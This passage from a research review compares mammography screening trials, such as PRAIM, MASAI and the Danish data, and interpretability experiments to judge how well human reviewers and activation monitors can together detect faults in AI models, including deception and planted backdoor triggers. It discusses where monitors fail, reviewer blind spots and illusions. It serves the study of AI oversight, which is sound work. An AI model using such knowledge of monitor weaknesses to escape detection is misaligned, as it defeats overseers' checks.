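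Kühl and colleagues partly corrected for this by adding cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later, which put the program ahead. But counting these later cancers may overstate the program's accuracy. A cancer diagnosed after six years may not have existed at the time of the mammogram, and the program may have responded to tissue that is common in women at high risk, as radiologists perhaps do when they pick up the gist signal. We can't tell from the data which measure is more accurate.

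*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* found a similar pattern. In that study, 92.7% of the cancers found at screening reached the cut-off, compared with only 40.0% of the interval cancers and 9.1% of negative examinations. Of the earlier mammograms on file for women whose cancer was found at screening, 41.9% had already reached the cut-off.

The same bias could affect a test of activation monitors. If researchers compile the list of known faults from those that people noticed, a monitor's correct alarms about other faults will count as false.

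### A two-way test in Germany

The Danish comparison used old images, so nobody acted on the program's alarms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied what happens when radiologists see them. Their study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. A program made by the company Vara scored every mammogram and applied two cut-offs:

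- It tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal". Radiologists who used Vara's viewer saw the tag before they read the images.
- It picked out the most suspicious 1.5%. The viewer showed no warning until a radiologist had judged such a case normal. It then displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

The program gave no verdict on the rest. Radiologists could also use their usual viewer, which showed neither tags nor alerts, and women whose two radiologists both did so formed the control group. The design shows what radiologists find when they overrule the program, and what the program finds after a radiologist has seen nothing wrong:

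| Situation | Examinations | Recalls | Cancers | Recalls that found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist overrules a visible "normal" tag | 154,891 | 1,905 | 20 | 1% |
| Same tag, hidden (control group) | 107,164 | 1,162 | 25 | 2% |
| Alert after a radiologist's normal reading | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 38% |

The yields of 1% and 38% differ mainly because of the base rate, not because the program's judgment is 38 times as good. The program had already put the images least likely to show cancer in the "normal" pile, while alerts come from the pile where cancers are most common. If 1 in 5,000 women in the normal pile had cancer, even a radiologist who caught every case and recalled only 1% of the healthy women would find cancer in 2% of recalls.

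The 38% also partly reflects the radiologists' judgment. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and only 541 led to a recall. The yield across all 2,233 alerts was 9%. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were cancers. Eisemann and colleagues may overstate the benefit when they write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram, often without the program, and could have caught some of them.

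Comparison with the control group weakly suggests that the "normal" tag may have made radiologists miss cancers. They found 23 cancers per 100,000 tagged examinations when the tag was hidden and 13 when it was visible. They also spent a median of 16 seconds reading tagged cases, compared with 30 seconds for cases without a verdict. But there were only 45 cancers, and the difference is barely larger than chance would explain. If radiologists had trusted the tag, they should also have recalled fewer of these women, but they recalled slightly more when they could see it (12 per 1,000, against 11 when it was hidden).

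How radiologists chose their viewer could also have produced the difference. Some switched to their usual viewer for suspicious images, partly because Vara's lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study. If they did this with some tagged images that looked odd, they moved cancers into the control group. The researchers changed their planned analysis after discovering the switching. After statistical adjustment, they estimated 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, at similar recall rates. This result depends on how well the adjustment worked, and some of the researchers work for Vara.

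The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the main analysis, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5%. Radiologists did catch cancers in the examinations tagged as normal, but they made about 95 recalls for each one.

### Dividing the work by risk score

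A Swedish trial called MASAI avoided the problem of self-selection by assigning 105,934 women at random. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. In the other, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report how the cancers were distributed among the first 40,000 women in the program's group:

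| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

A rule that recalled only women with a score of 10 would have missed 36 of these 244 cancers, or 15%. The program helped the radiologists with some of them by marking suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. The radiologists also had information the program lacked. About a quarter of the recalls below a score of 10 followed symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a lump is a specific fact missing from the formula.

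Radiologists made an even bigger difference by dismissing alarms. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have meant 2,875 recalls, but the radiologists recalled 416 of these women, and half of those recalled had cancer. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they recalled only 38.9% of the women in this group.

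The final results, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, add two years of follow-up. The table combines them with the earlier counts:

| | Program and radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
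| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Because specificity was the same in both groups, a laxer criterion can't explain the higher sensitivity. Radiologists supported by the program found more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

The benefit to patients is less certain. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 out of 420 in the program's group. Screening with the program found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance differences between the groups, most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light after the two years, or never. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction in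 interval cancers to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that the program did not make things much worse, and it did show that.

### Rare targets

Radiologists also miss cancers that they can see on the same images later. In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, radiologists reviewed the previous mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancers had been found at screening. They saw obvious signs in 22% and slight signs in another 32%. The reviewers knew that these women had cancer, which makes signs easier to find, but poor eyesight or a faint image can hardly explain why the obvious signs were missed.

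One cause is the *prevalence effect*, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial images of luggage for targets. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers:

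| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work. The pattern suggests that radiologists apply a stricter criterion when cancer is rare, but this may not fully explain the difference. The figures convert to a d′ of about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had changed, the laboratory miss rate would have been about 23%, given the extra false alarms, but it was 12%. With 50 cancers, the remaining difference could be due to chance, but the radiologists may also have searched more carefully when they knew they were in an experiment.

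Inattention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). The participants came from the general public, so the finding may not apply to radiologists.

How well people spot a target may depend on how common that kind of target is, not on how common targets are overall. Mitroff and Biggs studied players of a game about screening airport luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs note that one sign of breast cancer,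 distorted tissue structure, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. A reviewer of activations who regularly sees one type of fault could likewise remain poor at spotting a rarer one.

A fixed cut-off gives the same verdict on the same image however long ago the last cancer appeared. Practice cases can give people some of this consistency. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that adding known targets with immediate feedback reduced misses in a laboratory search, though mainly for the kinds of target used for practice. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case. Planting known faults could help keep reviewers of activations alert, but it may do little to help them find other kinds of fault.

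### Unexpected targets

People can also overlook something plainly visible because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In a 2013 experiment, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small white spots that may be cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

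Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, explain this as a side effect of efficient search. The eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, which is too short to identify everything nearby. Viewers therefore select what resembles the target, so a search for small white spots steers attention away from a gorilla. People also stop examining an object if they can't identify it soon enough, and an unexpected object takes longer to identify than a familiar one. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes studies that found the same blindness to medically important objects, such as a large breast mass.

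These experiments weaken a common argument for human inspection, that a person will notice a problem nobody thought to look for, because someone with a specific task may miss it. A program trained to detect nodules would miss the gorilla too, but a distance score might flag it. Someone who inspects activations for signs of deception is in the same position as the radiologists, and may notice other faults only if part of the job is to look without a particular target.

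### Deferring to the program

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a program's verdict even when it is wrong. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

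A person who is right only 20% of the time when the program is wrong provides little protection against its errors. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, since radiologists using a program that was wrong in 30% of cases might soon learn to distrust it. But a program that is nearly always right could be more dangerous, because its users rarely have reason to doubt it. Lång and colleagues likewise warn that over-reliance could grow over time in screening.

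Deferring to the score could also be useful. MASAI's designers let radiologists see the risk score first because they expected it to shift the radiologists' criterion. Knowing that cancer is rare among low scores should reduce false alarms there, and knowing that it is common among high scores should reduce misses. This prevalence effect helps when the score is right, but it makes radiologists more likely to miss a cancer that gets a low score, such as 2.

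### When does a combination beat its parts?

MASAI showed that radiologists with a program did better than radiologists without one. The trial had no group in which the program decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the program. This gap is common, and the two comparisons often have opposite results. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

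A likely reason is that people must decide when to trust the program. People who are less accurate than the program will often overrule it when it is right, while those who are more accurate can better tell which of its suggestions to ignore. The meta-analysis covers many tasks and older AI systems, so we can't use it to predict how well a particular monitor and reviewer will perform together.

Dividing the cases between a program and radiologists can avoid some of this difficulty. A 2022 study by Leibig and colleagues used past mammograms and let a program decide only the cases on which it was confident, leaving the rest to radiologists. As Eisemann and colleagues describe it, the combination did better than either the program or the radiologists alone. A program can therefore be better than radiologists on the cases where it is confident even if it is worse overall, as this one was. Kühl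 and colleagues note that when its cut-off matched a radiologist's sensitivity across all cases, it raised more false alarms, though they also warn that the study left out over a third of its participants.

### Person first or alarm first?

The order in which a person and a program judge a case determines which errors each can correct. The screening studies used several arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the radiologist saw before reading | What happened afterwards |
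|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, "normal" tag | The tag | Nothing further |
| PRAIM, alert | No warning | An alert if the radiologist had judged a suspicious case normal |
| MASAI | The risk score | Marks on suspicious areas, for scores of 8 or more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Nothing from the program | A group discussion of any case above the cut-off |

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the program acted as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the program's results while reading, so the program couldn't influence their first verdict. No study in the table varied the order alone, so we can only infer how much it matters.

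In the Danish data, if a radiologist had reviewed only the cases the program flagged, and had judged them as the first radiologists did, the two together would have caught 52% of the cancers. If the radiologist and the program had each judged every case, and either could raise an alarm, they would have caught 75%, with up to twice as many false alarms as one of them alone. The 52% is only a rough guide, because seeing the alarm first would probably change the radiologist's judgment, but a person who sees only flagged cases can never correct the program's misses.

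When the person judges first, the two verdicts stay separate and there is a record of what each would have decided alone, but the person has to look at every case. Having the program flag cases first means that most need little or no human attention, but the person's errors become more like the program's.

A monitor on activations may score millions of inputs, so reviewers can only look at a small sample of those it does not flag. In the Swedish results, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer they found, but only 212 with scores of 8 or 9. This suggests that reviewers looking for faults that a cut-off missed should take many of their cases from just below it. They should record a verdict on each case before they see its score. They also need some cases from the whole range, since a fault that the score doesn't measure could occur at any score.

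## How well can people read a model's features and circuits?

A reviewer who examines flagged activations must first work out what the features respond to. Researchers have tested this skill on neural networks since 2020, so the evidence doesn't depend on analogies with medicine. People do well when a feature is most active and much worse otherwise, but hardly any of the experiments asked them to find something wrong.

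### The two-image test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that many later studies adapted. The participant sees nine images that strongly excite one unit of an image network and nine that excite it least. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and picks the one that excites the unit more, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

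Borowski and colleagues compared two kinds of reference image, synthetic images and ordinary photographs. A program makes the synthetic images by starting with noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Researchers often used such images to show what a unit detects, although later work found that they can mislead. The researchers intended the photographs only as a baseline, but their ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and almost four seconds faster on correct answers. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

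In a test with two options, the share of correct answers estimates the AUC, so these results can be compared with those of the monitors described earlier. An accuracy of 92% corresponds to a d′ of about 2, and 82% to about 1.3. But these tests only measure how well people distinguish the images that activate a unit most strongly from those that activate it most weakly, and nearly all images fall in between.

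The photographs may have helped partly because the test images were photographs too. If a unit responds to fish scales, its top nine photographs will mostly show fish, and the correct test image will probably show a fish too. A participant can then choose correctly by recognizing the fish, without noticing the scales.

### Covering part of an image

Someone who knows what excites a unit should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. They placed one patch to lower the unit's activation as much as possible and the other to lower it as little as possible.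 Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

They were right 68% of the time with synthetic images as references, 66–67% with photographs or other references, and 60% with none, so the references added at most eight percentage points. They may have done that well without references by guessing that the unit responded to the most prominent object.

Photographs can show that a unit responds to dogs without showing whether it depends on the eyes or the whole face, since the two nearly always appear together. Synthetic images had no clear advantage in this test, though many researchers expected them to separate such causes.

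### Newer networks and weaker responses

Image networks had become much larger and more accurate by 2023, but Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that their units had not become easier to read. They ran the two-image test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The oldest network, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters and the largest had 89 million. People scored around 80% on all nine when the references were photographs. The newest designs looked slightly harder to read than GoogLeNet, though most of the differences between networks were too small to be statistically clear.

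The researchers then ran a harder version of the test on two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but chose less extreme test images, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These images still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of images do, but accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that people read well in the easy test were not necessarily readable in the harder one.

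Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the harder test was unfair because units might behave differently at their highest activations than just below them. They found no sign of this, as activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. People may have learned what a unit's top images look like without learning what drives its activation. A reviewer who names a feature based on its top examples runs the same risk, because most of the activations they later judge will be lower.

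### Right answers by elimination

Participants can also choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly exciting references include monkeys and one of the test images shows a monkey, the other image is probably the answer.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly exciting references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little or nothing about what it detects. Accuracy was 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, when it should have fallen to 50%.

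The 2023 study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues point out that the order reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline, because ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. However, a network with a lower baseline has more room to improve. Both networks covered a little under 60% of the distance between their baseline and a perfect score, so the corrected results are better read as a tie.

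### From single units to features

Some units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder* instead. It usually learns many more directions than the layer has units, and it rewrites each set of activations as a weighted sum of only a few of those directions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, checked whether learned directions are easier to read than units. They recruited 481 people and used a related method that suits the older networks they studied. After a first experiment with the usual test, they reduced the opportunity for elimination by choosing weakly exciting references from the same categories as the strongly exciting ones:

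| Network and test | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, elimination made harder | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, elimination made harder | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The advantage is consistent but modest. It didn't shrink when elimination became harder, so that shortcut probably doesn't explain it. However, the researchers reviewed the trials and concluded that they had only partly removed the shortcut.

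The 2026 study replaced the two-image test with tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw a feature's top images, with heat maps showing where in each image the feature was active. Some then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active, while others described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 people and features from six networks. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical click scored 86 for a network trained the traditional way, on labeled photographs. It scored between 71 and 80 for four newer networks of similar size that serve as all-purpose components in other systems. The newer networks were harder to read on both tasks.

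People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they read a network. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which ranked last of the six networks on the clicking task and on how well different people's descriptions agreed. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because there were only six networks and average confidence differed little between them. But it fits Kahneman and Klein's warning that people also feel sure of intuitions that have no good basis.

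### Recognizing a feature is not spotting a fault

These experiments all measure whether people can tell what a feature responds to, mostly at its extremes. A reviewer looking for faults has a different task. Participants in the two-image test know exactly one image is correct and have examples of what to look for. The reviewer may have examples only of normal activity, and there is usually no fault to find.

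A faulty model can also have readable features. If somebody trains a network to misclassify any photograph that contains a yellow sticker, its features for dogs and for yellow stickers may both be clear. To find the fault, a reviewer would have to realize that the sticker feature should not affect the answer, and none of the tests above measure that ability.

Reading the top examples can also produce a label that is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, explain that most studies test only whether a description fits the inputs that activate a unit most. Suppose a unit responds only to black dogs. The description "dogs" fits all of its top images, but most dogs don't activate it. A reviewer who relied on that label might see that the unit is inactive for a photograph of a white dog and suspect a fault in a healthy network.

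To check a description properly, people have to judge inputs from the whole range, which makes their mistakes matter more. Oikarinen and colleagues found that crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard. A worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them but would also mark about 129 of the other 990, so only 1 mark in 16 would be right. A majority vote of three workers would improve this to about 1 in 6, if their errors are independent. The problem of rare anomalies from the first section therefore arises even before anyone looks for faults.

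### Rating the features of language models

A language model's features respond to text, so the display usually shows passages with the activating words highlighted. In early studies, people looked at such a display and said how interpretable the feature seemed. Colin and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which one author rated 162 units and features and found the features much easier to interpret than the units.

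Later studies did not tell raters which kind of autoencoder had produced each feature. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which compared two kinds, twelve raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each of 342 features from two language models was interpretable. With answers scored from 0 for "no" to 2 for "yes", the newer kind scored 0.13 higher, too small a difference to show that it was better. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a similar study with five raters, found that they rated three kinds about equally.

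Crowd workers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) saw a larger difference between features and units when they rated interpretability from 0 to 100. For the task of making verbs agree with their subjects, the most important units averaged 30 and the most important features averaged 62. Randomly chosen features averaged 53. Features that matter for a task may therefore be easier to read than most, so published examples of circuits could give too favorable an impression.

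The main weakness of these ratings is that there is no known answer to check them against. A rater who says "yes" reports having found an explanation, but it may be wrong. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for which two of the researchers rated features together, warns of errors in both directions. The researchers thought they might have been overconfident about features that really respond to several things, and might have missed abstract features that their displays did not show well. Researchers have also found readable features in networks with random weights, so a high rating doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

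### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, devised a test for language models that has a known answer. The reader sees five short passages. Four activate a feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, does not activate it at all. The reader has to pick out the intruder, and random guessing is right 20% of the time.

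On 56 features from a small language model, people were right 65% of the time. If we assume they either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 56% of cases. Accuracy rose to 78% for the highest activations. It was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. The authors took the test themselves, so the figures describe people who knew the method well and had a stake in it.

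This test comes closest to anomaly detection of any in this section, because the reader has to notice what doesn't belong. It also allows for gestalt judgment, since the reader never has to put the feature into words. But the intruder is an ordinary passage unrelated to the feature, and every set of five passages always contains exactly one. To make the test more like a search for faults, researchers could include many sets with no intruder and let readers answer "none".

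### Agreement between people and programs

Two people who did the intruder test largely agreed on which features were hard. Their accuracies on 40 features had a correlation of 0.87, although each feature came with only three to five sets of passages. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated how plausible a program's explanations of features were. Their ratings also had a correlation of 0.87, and they made the same pass-or-fail decision on 92.5% of the features. They agreed only 70% of the time when choosing a label for a relation.

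This is much better than the agreement between radiologists glancing at mammograms. The readers had more time, though, and the tasks were different.

Language models can now do much of this reading. In the intruder test, Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, tended to do well on the same features as people did, with a correlation of 0.84 between their accuracies. People usually scored higher, but models have improved a great deal since then. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini each took a test that involves explaining a feature and predicting its activations. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. The match rate may overstate their agreement, because two judges who answer "inactive" for most passages will often match even if they disagree about the rest.

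Automated scores seem to track human reading best when they come from the same test that people take. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) automated the two-image test and found a high correlation with human results. When Paulo and Belrose used a quicker method that only measured how similar the passages were, the correlation with human accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.48. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examined several standard measures of how interpretable an image network's features are, such as how few are active at once. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a score designed to imitate a human reader. A threshold on any one of them would therefore be a poor substitute for asking people whether they can read a feature.

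### Do experts read features better?

In a second experiment with 23 people, Borowski and colleagues compared lay participants with experts, who knew about such synthetic images or at least about image networks. They had expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference, though the group was too small to rule out a modest advantage. Two of the researchers also took part in the test with covered images, and the kind of reference image they saw made little difference for them too.

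The result was very different for mammograms. Radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones at a glance, but psychology students could not. This is probably because the two-image test mostly requires recognizing animals, objects and textures, which everyone has practiced since childhood. People have no such everyday practice reading activation tables or circuit diagrams, so expertise could matter more there. The language-model studies above don't settle this, because none compared experts with lay readers on the same features.

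### Reading circuits

A circuit is harder to read than a feature because the reader also has to understand how its parts work together. Researchers often use *attribution graphs*, circuit diagrams whose arrows show how much each feature or unit contributes to others and to the model's answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *ADAG* that all earlier work of this kind relied on ad hoc human interpretation. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which several people read the same attribution graph or circuit diagram and their readings were scored against a known answer.

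Arora and colleagues did run a small test of one step. They used a circuit that Llama 3.1 8B uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had already sorted its units by hand into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". One expert and one automated system described each group from the same examples. A language model then used only the description to predict the group's measured behavior, and the score was the correlation between prediction and measurement:

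| What the description had to predict | Expert | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Which words in the prompt drive the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Which answers the group favors or suppresses | 0.65 | 0.81 |

For the words in the prompt, the expert did better on four of the eight groups and the system on the other four. For the effect on answers, the system did better on seven and tied on one. The comparison favored the system because the researchers used the best of its 20 descriptions for each group and had a language model score the descriptions. Because the comparison covered only one expert and one circuit, it is weak evidence about people in general. It also tested descriptions of the separate groups, not whether anyone understood the whole circuit.

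The same paper contains the material for a better test. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues switched off an automatically found group that supplies the names of capital cities, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. When they switched off a group linked to Dallas and Texas, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Researchers could show people the graph, ask them to predict such changes, and compare the predictions with what the model does. Researchers could then test whether people can spot faults by mixing in graphs from a model with a planted fault and asking which ones look wrong.

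## When do people see patterns in model internals that are not there?

A person can describe a feature correctly and still be wrong about the model it came from. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask which structures found inside networks are only patterns in the input, which show how the model processes that input, and which exist only in the researchers' minds. Only the last kind is pareidolia in the strict sense. In most of the documented illusions in interpretability, the display does contain the pattern, but the pattern comes from the input or from the method that produced the display, and the viewer attributes it to the model.

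### Letters and faces in noise

In a 2003 experiment, Gosselin and Schyns showed people thousands of images of visual noise and told them that half contained the letter S. None did, but the participants often reported seeing one. When the researchers subtracted the average of the "no" images from the average of the "yes" images, the result looked like a faint S, so the participants were saying "yes" when the noise happened to resemble the letter they expected.

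A program that compares each image with a stored S and flags any match above a cut-off would make the same mistake. If the cut-off is low enough to catch faint letters, some noise will pass it. The participants had a reason to set a low cut-off because they believed half the images contained the letter. A reviewer who expects to find deception in a model likewise has a template to compare against and a reason to accept weak matches.

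Some images produce more illusions than others. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, propose a simple model in which a face needs two eyes, a nose and a mouth, each in its own region of the image. Suppose each of these four features turns up by chance λ times per region on average. A region then contains exactly one copy of the right feature, and none of the other three, with probability λe^(−4λ). The chance that all four regions do is

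P = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

Illusory faces are most common when λ is 1/4, which gives each region one feature on average. At λ = 0.05, they are about 25 times rarer because the image has too few features to make a face. At λ = 1, they are over 600 times rarer because stray features nearly always spoil the arrangement.

Hamilton and colleagues then showed people noise images with different amounts of fine detail and asked how many faces each contained, from zero to nine. As predicted, people reported the most faces at a medium level of detail, and this was also true of those who saw few faces overall. If people respond to displays of activations the same way, smoothing a noisy heat map could create false patterns as well as remove real detail, though nobody seems to have tested this.

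Face-detection programs with a fixed cut-off of 10% confidence showed the same peak on 5,000 noise images, after the researchers had fine-tuned them to detect a wider range of faces. Programs trained only on human faces mostly detected no faces in photographs of face-like objects. Training on animal faces made one program nearly twice as good at finding these objects, and another about four times as good. How readily people and programs detect illusory faces therefore seems to depend on how broad a definition of a face they have learned.

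### Saliency maps that ignore the model

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a network trained on photographs with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. After each step they redrew the map for a photograph of a bird. Random weights contain no learned information about birds, so a map that explains the network's answer should look very different from the original.

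Maps from a method called Guided Backprop did not change, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using a network. A viewer who saw a bird's outline highlighted would naturally conclude that the network was responding to the bird.

Another method, integrated gradients, roughly multiplies each pixel's value by the network's sensitivity to that pixel. The bird remained visible in its maps after the researchers randomized several blocks of the network. In an image of a white digit on a black background, for example, the black pixels have a value of zero, so the product is zero whatever the weights are, and the digit stands out in any network's map.

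A threshold rule could have made the same mistake, depending on what it measured. Adebayo and colleagues compared the original maps with the randomized ones in several ways. For integrated gradients, two measures of visual structure stayed high, as did a rank correlation that ignored each pixel's sign (whether it counted for or against the answer). The maps would have passed a threshold on any of these measures, as they might have passed a person's inspection. When the rank correlation included the sign, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

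Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized over 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images. Their integrated-gradients maps still outlined the digits, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the maps for legitimate explanations.

Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the tests. Later researchers questioned the tests. If an image contains one prominent object, almost any map will highlight it, so maps may look similar because of the image rather than the method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised test that controls where the relevant features are by combining several objects or parts of objects in one image. Guided Backprop passed that version. Failing the original test is still a good reason not to trust a method's map of a single bird,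 but the method may be informative on more crowded images.

### One unit, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activate single units in BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, its top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Each collection suggested a clear meaning for the unit, but the three meanings are unrelated.

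The researchers then checked how often people see a pattern when there is no reason to expect one. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Some of the top examples came from single units and others from random directions in activation space:

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
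|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Units did no better than random directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the researchers gave no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the true rates for units and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage points either way.

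Annotators found patterns in the top sentences more often than in random sets, so the top sentences really were alike. But that doesn't mean the unit represents what they share. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along any direction in activation space tend to be similar to each other. The four collections in the study also occupy separate regions of that space, so each one supplies a different group of similar sentences.

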